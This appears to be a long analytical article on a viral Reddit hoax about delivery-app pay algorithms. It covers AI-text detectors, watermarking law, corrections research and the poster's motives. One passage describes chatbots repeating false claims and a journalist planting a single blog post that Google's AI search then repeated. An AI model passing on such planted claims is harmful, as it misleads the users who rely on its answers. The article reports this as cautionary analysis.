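Google marked its images before Europe's new marking rules took effect. Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide generative AI systems must now mark the images, video, audio and text those systems produce in a machine-readable form. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date, while older systems had until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). When that grace period ended, Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

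People and organisations that use these systems have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to another law firm, Cobalt. EBU overstates the requirement when it writes that the Act has required labels on all AI-generated or modified content since August. Cobalt notes, for instance, that companies don't have to mark content that was already in circulation by then.

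The duty on providers is more useful in a case like the badge, because a forger is unlikely to label a forgery but the software adds its mark automatically. The European Commission has published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Companies still use different marks, so the law does not guarantee that one checker will recognise them all.

California passed a similar law, the AI Transparency Act, in 2024. It requires providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in AI-made images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free tool for detecting them. Unlike the EU's law, it doesn't require hidden marks in text. An amendment in October 2025 postponed the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

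Companies have begun to respond to the European requirement. Anthropic described in August how it would mark text from Claude, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), and OpenAI announced on 5 October that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU. Nobody reported finding a watermark in the text of the Reddit post, so the evidence about whether AI wrote it comes mainly from its wording.

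## Whether AI wrote the post

The Verge ran the full 586-word post through three chatbots and several free AI text detectors, which estimate from the wording alone whether AI wrote a text. Copyleaks, GPTZero, Pangram, Gemini and Claude rated the post as likely AI-generated. ZeroGPT and QuillBot rated it as human-written, and ChatGPT's answer was inconclusive.

The article doesn't give the tools' scores or versions, so "likely" might mean 60% or 99%. Elissa Welle's verdict of "most likely AI-generated" appeared under a firmer headline ("an AI scam") and a weaker subheading ("might be AI-generated"). Engadget wrote "may have been", and Jones wrote "apparently". Alex Shultz was certain, and in the passage that Pixel Envy quotes, he cites his messages with the poster and the AI-made internal document. The document is a fair reason to suspect the post, because someone who forges 18 pages with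 AI probably wouldn't write 586 words by hand. But it is evidence about the poster's habits, and the poster could still have written this post without AI.

### How text detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. They use a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, which writes by estimating the probability of each possible next word. The same program can go through a finished text and calculate how probable each of the writer's words was. AI tends to choose probable words, so a very predictable text looks more like AI. A common measure is perplexity:

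perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here, p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n words in the text. If four words have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%, their perplexity is about 2.8, as if the writer had chosen from roughly three equally likely words each time. If the probabilities are 10%, 1%, 10% and 1%, the perplexity is about 32. The simplest detector in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the average logarithm of these probabilities, which is the same measure on a different scale.

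Detectors based on predictability do poorly on formulaic human writing and on less predictable AI writing. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested two such detectors in *Humanized but Still True?*, using US federal agency texts and rewrites of them by 2026 models. Given one human text and one AI text, the detectors ranked the AI text as more AI-like only 37% and 39% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

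Other detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort texts. Pangram's developers pair human texts with AI texts that closely match them, which pushes the classifier to learn how people and AI write differently rather than rely on differences in subject matter. They also search for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and train it further on them.

Classifiers do better on recent models but still miss some kinds of text. For *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) had leading AI models rewrite passages from mathematical papers. Given text extracted from the pages, Pangram 4 detected 69% of the ordinary prose but only 32% of the proofs. Two predictability-based tools, set to wrongly flag one human passage in a thousand, detected less than 1% of either. The post contains no mathematics, so this weakness matters more for the formula-filled AllocNet-T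 document.

### How accurate they are

The research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial AI-text detectors in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words, close to the length of the post. The human passages came from 99 well-known writers and all predated ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro generated the AI passages, some from a basic prompt and some from a prompt that included five samples of an author's work to imitate.

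| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| AI with a basic prompt, missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| AI imitating an author, missed | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |
| AI imitating a blogger, missed | 4 of 99 | 6 of 99 | 19 of 99 |

The detector's error rate could be above zero even though it made no errors on 495 passages. A detector that wrongly flags 1 in 200 human passages would have about an 8% chance of making no errors in a test this size. An angry confession by an unknown Reddit user may also be harder to judge than a published author's work.

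An earlier and larger test gave similar results. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human texts, including blogs, news and reviews, and matching AI texts from four models. With each detector's threshold set at the midpoint of its scale, Pangram flagged none of the human texts as AI and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI texts, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human texts and missed 0.3% to 2.9% of the AI texts. At the same setting, RoBERTa, an older open-source detector, flagged 95% of the human texts.

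Short texts are harder for detectors to classify. On passages of under 50 words, false positive rates reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, both on restaurant reviews. The post is more than 500 words long, but each of the poster's messages that Newton quotes is well under 50.

AI detectors don't seem to have special trouble with Reddit posts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from a collection that includes Reddit posts, and on texts from recent AI models. Neither tool made a mistake.

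Other researchers are much less impressed. Patrick Traynor and his colleagues found commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts", according to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors*. hCaptcha, which sells tools for telling people from bots, tried five detectors from the top of its search results, where many people find one, and none beat chance. The test is undated, so the detectors may have improved since.

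A detector's error rate also depends on how its users read the results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false positives when GPTZero gives a clear "AI" verdict. The false positive rate rises about tenfold if users also count "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts as AI. Without the scores, nobody can tell which kind of verdict The Verge received.

### Five verdicts against two

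The Verge's results split five to two in favor of AI authorship, but the tools don't deserve equal weight. Pangram and GPTZero have done well in several independent tests. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first and GPTZero second among seven detectors. That ranking left out Copyleaks, ZeroGPT and QuillBot, as did the tests by Epoch AI and by Jabarian and Imas.

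Suppose that the odds of AI authorship start at even, and that a good detector, which catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, flags the post. By Bayes' theorem, the odds rise to 90 to 1. Now suppose that two poor detectors, which each miss 40% of AI texts and correctly clear 95% of human ones, rate the post as human. Each verdict multiplies the odds by 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42, so the odds fall to about 16 to 1. That still leaves a 94% chance that AI wrote the post, even though two of the three detectors rated it as human.

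That calculation assumes that the detectors' errors are independent, which they probably aren't. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero both did worst on scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author, missing 48% and 36% of them respectively. Two detectors with similar training can also wrongly flag the same human text. A second "AI" verdict therefore adds less evidence than the first, and a fifth may add very little.

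It is hard to tell how similar the commercial tools GPTZero and Pangram are. Epoch AI describes GPTZero as measuring predictability, while *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes it as a trained classifier. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), the two tools gave different results for 118 of 1,000 articles. Pangram flagged 108 of those articles for AI use, while GPTZero rated them as human.

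In January 2026, the general chatbots Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT were considerably worse than the best detectors at telling whether a person or AI had written a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models on a sample of 860 documents. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was right about 75% of them. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, both released in December 2025, were right about 82%. For comparison, a program that answered "AI" every time would have scored 68%, because AI had written or reworded 581 of the documents.

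Chatbots have since become much better at detecting AI writing. Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, scored 94% when the researchers gave equal weight to each mix of human and AI writing, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human documents. Pangram flagged none, though one of the researchers works for Pangram.

The post's fame makes it hard to retest reliably with a chatbot from late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 has knowledge up to June 2026, so it may have learned from news coverage that the post was a hoax. If it rated the post as AI-written, nobody could be sure that it had relied on the wording.

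### How common AI-written posts are

A flag from a detector is more convincing when AI-written posts are common. Here is what would happen if someone ran 1,000 Reddit posts through the good detector from the last example, which catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones:

| | If 10% of posts are AI-written | If 1% of posts are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written posts flagged | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
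| Human-written posts flagged | 9 of 900 | about 10 of 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 48% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns, but the second has so many human posts that the 1% it wrongly flags slightly outnumber the AI posts it catches. A moderator who removed every flagged post there would remove more human posts than AI ones. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 90% of the flags would be right even if only 1% of posts were AI-written.

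There is no reliable figure for the share of Reddit posts that AI writes, and it would be a poor starting point here because The Verge did not pick this post at random. The person who posted it sent reporters a fake technical paper and a badge with Google's AI watermark. If those facts alone made AI authorship as likely as not, a flag from the same detector would raise the probability to about 99%.

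The 99% figure applies only if the alternative is that a person wrote the post without any help from AI. Detectors make far more mistakes on text that a person wrote and AI edited, which is a real possibility here.

### A clean post and misspelt messages

The post is in clean English, but the poster's messages and Reddit replies contain errors. This contrast is the best evidence that AI wrote the post that doesn't depend on a detector. In one message quoted by Platformer, the poster complained that news organisations wanted "far more personal informatin than I am willing to risk".

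The contrast is suggestive, but people often take more care over something they publish than over a chat message. A spelling checker would have caught "informatin", and the rest of that message is in good English. The post also isn't especially formal. It uses "algo" and "garbage $3 order", and describes drivers who "get grinded into dust", where most editors would use "ground". But chatbots can write slang on request, so this is only weak evidence of a human author.

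The poster claimed to have been drunk, which makes the clean text harder to explain. Someone drunk and angry would probably make more mistakes in a 586-word post than in a short message to a reporter the next day. The most likely explanation is that the poster had help with the post but not with the messages. A chatbot may have written the post from a short prompt or edited a full draft, and the misspelt messages are equally consistent with both.

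Detectors also have trouble telling AI-written text from human writing that AI has edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on research paper abstracts. Neither tool flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. After AI had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%, although some of those originals may already have contained AI writing.

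Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what "AI-written" means. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even if the model changed only a few words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only when AI has done a certain amount of editing. A reporter who wants to know whether someone invented the story is asking a different question from a teacher who wants to know whether a student used a chatbot at all.

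Translation causes similar uncertainty. Someone who writes poor English might draft a post in another language and have AI translate it, or have a chatbot correct a rough English draft. Desai and colleagues left 2,002 human documents out of their false-positive test because some might have involved machine translation. Their very low error rates are therefore weak evidence of how detectors classify a true story that has been machine-translated.

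All five "AI" verdicts could therefore be reasonable even if a person drafted the post and used AI to polish it. Running more detectors wouldn't settle whether that happened, because they would analyze the same polished sentences. An earlier draft or the poster's chatbot history would be much more useful, but neither has come to light.

### How well people recognise AI writing

Most readers had only the post to go on, and people are generally bad at telling whether AI wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether AI had written personal self-descriptions. They were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. In other research it cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

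People do no better with news. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements, and on average they rated human and AI texts as equally likely to come from a machine. Professional experience doesn't necessarily help. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews earlier research, including a study of 63 university lecturers who recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

People who often write with AI can do far better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid people to judge whether non-fiction articles were AI-generated, as half of them were. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged 52% of the human ones. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

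Five frequent users then judged 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one. Individuals sometimes did much worse. One of the five caught just 17% of the articles from OpenAI's o1-pro, and none of those disguised as human writing. The researchers had also chosen most of the group because they resembled an early participant who did extremely well, so ordinary chatbot users may not match them. The study tested articles rather than social media posts, where writers follow fewer conventions.

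The frequent users looked for words that AI overuses, formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does, while the inexperienced group tended to believe the opposite. The post's clean English was therefore a sensible reason for Reddit users to become suspicious. They could also compare the post with the poster's replies, which the people in these experiments could not do.

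Readers may also confuse AI writing with false writing. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people recognised the origin of 58.6% of AI-written fake content but only 44.6% of AI-written truthful content. Some may have assumed that AI wrote the dubious claims and humans wrote the believable ones. Many readers already found the hoax's claims believable, so the same assumption would have led them to think a human wrote it.

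### AI-written and false are different things

A real employee might have used a chatbot to disguise their style, as Slashdot commenters suggested, and the fear of being recognised has become more reasonable since the hoax. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments from the text alone, without searching the web. Having AI reword a text gives only partial protection. Claude Opus 5.5 identified who wrote 32 of 34 stories by writers whose work was very familiar to it, and an average of 27.5 after AI rewrote the stories. People who have published little are much safer, because the models have seen too little of their writing to recognise it.

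This innocent explanation accounts for the detector results and the difference in English, but not for the badge, which a real Uber employee would have had no need to forge. An employee of another company might conceivably have forged an Uber badge to hide where they worked, but they would have been framing a competitor while asking reporters to trust them. The forgeries are therefore a much better reason to doubt the poster than the detector results.

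Even if AI certainly wrote the post, its claims could still be true. A chatbot could write an equally angry confession about how DoorDash used tips between 2017 and 2019, taking every fact from the New York settlement. A good detector would probably flag that confession as AI-written, even though it was true. If someone then changed the sums of money to make the confession false, the detector's result would hardly change, because it depends on the writing style.

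It does matter who supplied the allegations. A chatbot has no access to a delivery company's private software, so any inside details it made up could be right only by luck or because similar facts were already public. If a person supplied the details and the chatbot only wrote them up, their value depends on what that person knew. Desai and colleagues tried to separate these cases by asking models who had come up with a text's ideas as well as who had written its prose. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the ideas in 97% of cases, with each mix of human and AI work weighted equally. But a test like this could at best show that a person came up with the desperation score, and that person could have invented it.

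## Denials, harm and the question of motive

DoorDash and Uber denied the allegations on 3 January, before reporters had exposed the forgeries. The post had not named either company, and neither knew who had posted it.

Tony Xu spoke only for DoorDash. He called the practices appalling and added that "if true, whoever is operating in this manner should be ashamed", as Pringle reported, so the post could still have been about a competitor. Uber's Andrew Macdonald went further and suspected that the post was "completely made up", according to Axios, in which case no delivery company was guilty of what it alleged.

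Macdonald could know what Uber Eats does but could only guess about the rest of the industry, so "I suspect" was the right wording. PR Daily's *A Reddit hoax went viral. Then DoorDash and Uber Eats fired back* dropped those two words and reported his suspicion as an unqualified claim. Uber was blunter by the time The Verge exposed the hoax. Its spokesperson Noah Edwardsen told the site that the claims were fake and "dead wrong".

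These denials are weak evidence about the practices, because a guilty company would probably have denied them too. They are still some evidence, because both companies employ many engineers who could contradict a detailed lie and embarrass the company that told it. According to TBPN Digest, Casey Newton thought flat denials were appropriate for companies so sure of their position.

One of Xu's arguments was poor. According to The Independent, he asked why a company would charge for faster delivery and then not deliver faster. The obvious answer is that the company would collect the fee without doing the work, which is what the poster had alleged.

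### Replying to a post that named nobody

DoorDash was the first company to respond. Elizabeth Jarvis-Shean, its chief corporate affairs officer, told Axios that if people are discussing the industry or "a platform like ours", DoorDash wants them to know that the story isn't about DoorDash. She said the company would have responded the same way had it known the post was a hoax. She compared the post to a house fire, which you put out before arguing about whether it was arson.

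A denial risks attaching a company's name to an accusation. DoorDash's name became attached to this one, appearing in the titles of *The DoorDash Deep Throat scam lays bare our new era of untruthiness* and the IBTimes UK article, although the forged badge and the AllocNet-T document both pointed to Uber.

Xu's reply can't fully explain why people suspected DoorDash, because The Independent reported that rumours about the company had prompted him to respond. On 4 January, the day after his denial, SanDiegoVille reported calls to boycott DoorDash and similar apps without mentioning any denial from the company. A copy of the article saved in June 2026 still carried no correction.

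Roehm and Tybout (2006), in *When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond*, ran three experiments on whether a scandal at one brand damages people's opinion of its competitors. They found that a competitor's denial helped if the scandal had already spread to it, but could backfire if it hadn't. By 3 January, many commenters had decided the post was about DoorDash, so a denial was more likely to help DoorDash. Uber had less to gain from a public denial, at least until the badge came out.

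A denial may still do little for a company that people already suspect. In 1981, Alice Tybout, Bobby Calder and Brian Sternthal tested responses to a rumour that McDonald's put worms in its hamburgers. People who heard the rumour thought less of the restaurant, and a direct refutation did not repair the damage. Asking them about their own visits to McDonald's worked better, because it brought other things to mind. DoorDash's page combined the two approaches, rebutting the allegations and also telling readers that more than 8 million people had delivered for DoorDash in 2024 and earned over $16 billion. Redirecting attention might be harder for a company with a known history of pay disputes than for one facing a rumour with no such history behind it.

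Even if everyone had believed DoorDash's denial, it would not have protected the company from a general loss of trust in delivery apps. ScienceBlog describes a study that tracked online comments about Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Chrysler for about 18 months. When one company recalled cars, people complained more about that company and then about its rivals, an effect the researchers called a "perverse halo". Ames (2017), in *Brands May Suffer Impact from Rivals' Bad Press*, notes that the spread depends on certain conditions. The recalls also involved real faults in named products, so the study gives only a rough idea of what an invented scandal at an unnamed company would do.

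PR Daily concluded that both companies were right to respond quickly. That is a reasonable judgement, but the article includes no customer survey or order figures to support it. To measure whether the denial worked, DoorDash would have had to compare people who saw only the allegations with people who also saw Xu's reply. If the company did this, it hasn't published the results.

### Writing for chatbots

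According to Axios, DoorDash wanted its rebuttal on one page that could serve as a central source for customers, journalists and large language models. Many chatbots search the web before answering, then summarise what they find. If someone asks whether DoorDash has a desperation score, a chatbot can easily find and use a page that denies it in those words.

False information from AI can cause practical problems for companies. In PRNEWS's *AI Recycled a Dead Promotion and Sent Customers to a Client’s Doors* (2026), a public relations team describes a restaurant chain that gave away food to teachers and nurses in 2025 and decided not to repeat the offer. AI answers presented the old promotion as current, and customers turned up for it.

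Chatbots have also repeated inventions. In June 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked 11 leading chatbots about a false claim that flight data showed China sending military aid to Iran by cargo plane. The claim was six days old, and six of the 11 repeated it as fact. In *Google's AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles*, Myle describes a journalist who published one blog post falsely claiming to be a champion hot-dog eater. Google's AI search features were repeating the claim within 24 hours.

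That stunt probably worked because no other page discussed the journalist's hot-dog career. By contrast, within a week many articles had explained that the evidence in the delivery hoax was fake. The chatbots have also changed since these tests. When the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported that chatbots had repeated misinformation, Google objected that the charity had used outdated Gemini models through a developer channel. The company said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims.

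Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the delivery allegations, so it isn't known whether chatbots repeated them or whether DoorDash's page made any difference. A useful test would have put the same questions to several chatbots, with and without web search, and recorded which pages they cited. It would have had to start in the first days of January, because chatbots' answers now can't show what they told users before the hoax was exposed.

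A good chatbot answer about the hoax would include the forged evidence as well as the company's denial. DoorDash's page, dated 3 January, calls the allegations part of "a recent viral post" and does not mention any forgery. A chatbot that relied only on this page would tell users that DoorDash disputes the claims, but would omit the best reason to distrust the person who made them.

A more serious problem with using a company's own page as the main source about its conduct is that the page may be misleading. A chatbot that had relied on DoorDash's old checkout message about tips, for example, would have misled users about where their money went.

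### Who lost out

Engadget argued that the post directly harmed nobody, except perhaps companies that train AI on Reddit data. The coverage is consistent with this, since none of it reports a fall in orders, a lost job or an attack on anyone. But indirect harm also matters, and some people had more to lose than the delivery companies did.

The companies faced boycott calls and had to spend time on denials. SanDiegoVille doubted that a boycott would last, because people who dislike delivery apps keep using them. A lasting boycott would have quickly hurt the drivers the post claimed to defend, because they are paid by the order and would have lost work when customers deleted the app.

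The tipping claim could have done similar damage. Someone who believes that the company cuts base pay when customers tip well has a reason to tip less. Under DoorDash's stated pay rule, the driver would then lose the full amount of the reduction, unless the customer made it up in cash. SanDiegoVille said drivers increasingly recommend cash tips, but these are possible only when customers meet their driver and have cash to give. No published data show whether tips changed after the post.

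Reporters lost parts of a weekend checking the forgeries, and drivers' complaints became associated with a fraud. Hundreds of people on a Reddit forum for delivery drivers had thanked the poster for confirming what they already felt, according to *The DoorDash Deep Throat scam lays bare our new era of untruthiness*. Los Deliveristas Unidos, which represents delivery workers in New York City, told Restaurant Business that the claims were disturbing because "they fit a pattern delivery workers know all too well".

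The group had good reason to say so, given its long fight with the apps over pay and tips. But the story's fit with the industry's record doesn't help much in deciding whether it was true, since a hoax by someone who had read about that record would fit it as well as a real whistleblower's account. T. Kenny Fountain, an academic who studies how conspiracy theories spread online, told Business Insider that people are drawn to rumours about systems they can't see into. Pay algorithms are an example. Even Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who has studied bias in language models, said she would have believed the post if she had seen it.

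Nick Heer, who writes Pixel Envy, thought the companies' record was a reason to be more sceptical of the post. He argued that critics did not need an anonymous Reddit post, because there was already plenty of evidence that delivery apps underpay and endanger workers. In his view, "being too credulous undermines the documented failures of these platforms" by causing confusion.

Los Deliveristas and Heer can both be right, since workers can recognise their own experience in a false story that also makes that experience easier to dismiss. They differ over what people should cite. Human Rights Watch names its sources, describes its method and gives figures that a company can challenge. The post did none of this, and anyone who had built a case on it had to start again on 5 January.

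Amazon has disputed a better-supported account of how an app treats its delivery drivers. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, published a report on Mentor, an app that monitors their driving and rates them from "Fantastic Plus" to "Poor". A driver who brakes hard to avoid a child can lose points, and a low enough score can lead to dismissal. According to Business Insider, a former Amazon driver wrote the report and interviewed six others. Amazon replied that the data were incomplete and that staff adjust the app for conditions such as weather. Six interviews can't show how often Mentor treats drivers unfairly, but both sides agree that the app exists, so they can argue about how it works. That wasn't possible with the desperation score, because there was nothing to examine.

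### Beliefs that survive a correction

The Independent reported that people online were still raging about the post's contents after Platformer had debunked it. Some may not have seen the correction. Others may have been angry about real practices, such as DoorDash's old tipping model. Still others may have accepted the correction but remained influenced by the story.

Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In one experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the messages gave them another cause, such as signs of arson.

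On average, corrections remove most of the effect of false information, but not quite all of it. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with a total of 6,527 participants and found that the average effect remaining after a correction was a correlation of −0.05. Zero would have meant that people reasoned as if they had never seen the false information.

The hoax met several conditions that made corrections less effective in that analysis. People had often seen the claim more than once, the correction came days later, and the claim matched what many already believed. Corrections also worked better when they came from the source of the false information, but the poster never admitted to the hoax.

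The warehouse experiment suggests that corrections offering another explanation would have helped most. Learning that a badge was fake doesn't tell a customer why dinner was late, or a driver why last week's pay was low. The rigged-algorithm story still explains both. Harry Campbell's account of priority delivery gives the customer another possible reason, which is that someone else may have paid to go first. A driver's low pay is harder to explain, because the companies don't publish enough about how they set it.

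These studies can't show how many people still believe in the desperation score. Most also tested claims the researchers knew to be false, whereas reporters proved only that the poster's evidence was forged. A reader who still cites the AllocNet-T document as proof is holding on to a debunked belief, but one who now thinks that some delivery apps might personalise pay isn't necessarily doing so.

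### Dismissing a real leak

The hoax could also make people doubt things that are true. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can more easily call genuine evidence fake, a problem the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend." *The DoorDash Deep Throat scam lays bare our new era of untruthiness* raised the worry that powerful people could dismiss authentic leaks in the same way.

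In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno report five survey experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, on whether politicians gain support by calling real scandals misinformation. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a made-up response in which the politician called the story misinformation. This response raised support for the politician, and was more effective than apologising or staying silent. It worked against written reports of a scandal but was largely ineffective against video.

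False denials worked against written evidence in the experiments, and a leak from a delivery company would most likely consist of emails, pay records or technical papers. But voters often want to forgive a politician from their own party, and few people feel that way about an app. The experiments also measured support right after people read the denial, whereas a company would have to maintain its denial while reporters called former employees and regulators asked for records.

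The hoax wasn't a case of the liar's dividend, because the evidence was fake. None of the coverage describes Uber or DoorDash later using the hoax to dismiss a genuine leak. When Business Insider asked about the New York tipping settlement, DoorDash's spokesperson said that it concerned an outdated pay model. The company could not plausibly have called the settlement fake, since the attorney general had published it, but it would be easier to dismiss a few screenshots from an anonymous employee that way.

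That employee may also meet more suspicious reporters. In Nieman Reports' *‘I Felt That I Had to Correct the Record’*, Mark MacGann, the former Uber lobbyist behind the Uber Files, described how his first agreement with journalists broke down. A reporter came to his home in the south of France expecting to leave with all his computers, hard drives and notebooks. MacGann didn't feel safe and thought the reporter had made no effort to tell him what to expect, so he cancelled the agreement at once.

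The hoaxer also broke off contact when a reporter asked for more, and to a reporter the two cases might have looked much the same. MacGann had genuine documents and later took them elsewhere, but a more timid source might have given up. If newsrooms respond to the hoax by demanding everything on the first day, they will catch more forgers but lose some genuine sources like MacGann.

### Motive

No reporter has established why the poster posted the hoax. Alexios Mantzarlis told Platformer that he had "no idea of the motive" and assumed it was a prank. Newton's favourite guess is that the poster was a bored teenager, according to TBPN Digest.

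The carelessness and timing of the forgeries both fit a prank. The badge began as a reporter's own photo, so it can't have existed before reporters got in touch. Someone planning a serious operation would probably have had proof of employment ready when the post went up. This looks more like a person who wrote a story, was surprised by its success, and improvised when strangers began asking questions.

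The poster went to a lot of trouble for a joke, though, corresponding with several newsrooms and producing an 18-page document for them. Pranksters also often want people to know they pulled it off, and this one never came forward. PR Daily reported that moderators deleted the post, so the poster may not even have taken it down.

Alex Shultz, quoted by Pixel Envy, thought the poster meant to defame Uber Eats. The two forgeries that the poster shared privately support that view, because both named Uber. The public evidence does not support it. The post that millions of people saw didn't name Uber Eats and used the name of a fee that DoorDash charges, and the poster let commenters blame DoorDash all weekend.

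The poster may have forged the badge and document to get a newspaper to name Uber, which would have done more damage than an anonymous accusation. A simpler explanation is that the poster had to claim to work somewhere when Newton asked for proof, and after picking Uber for the badge, needed the document to come from Uber too. In that case, Uber may have been a convenient choice rather than the target.

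According to TBPN Digest, Newton also wondered whether activity on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, might show that someone was trying to profit from a fall in Uber's or DoorDash's shares, or from the moment the hoax collapsed. He offered no evidence of such a bet.

The timing would have made it hard, though not impossible, to profit from a stock trade. The post took off on Friday 2 January, and much of its spread happened over the weekend, when US stock exchanges are closed. Both companies had denied the story before trading resumed on Monday, the day The Verge exposed the hoax, so anyone betting on a fall would have had little time to profit. Leaving the company unnamed would also have been a strange choice for a trader, who couldn't know whose shares would drop. Betting sites stay open at weekends, so those objections don't apply to Polymarket.

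A driver or former employee with a real grievance is at least as plausible as a teenager. Such a person would know the complaints well, might feel that true accounts had been ignored, and would have a reason to keep pressing reporters to publish. No direct evidence supports this either. The messages and forgeries fit all of these motives, and the poster could have had more than one.

None of the coverage identifies the poster or mentions a lawsuit, a police investigation or a suspicious trade. No reporter described checking trading records, so the coverage doesn't rule out such a trade.

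A company that wanted to identify the poster could sue the unknown person and ask a court to order Reddit to hand over its records on the account. If the poster was telling the truth about the library Wi-Fi, those records might lead only to a library. A defamation case over a post that named nobody would also be difficult to win, though the Uber forgeries sent to reporters might give Uber a better claim. And a company that sued would have to argue in court that the allegations were false, which could allow the other side to ask for records of how its software sets drivers' pay.
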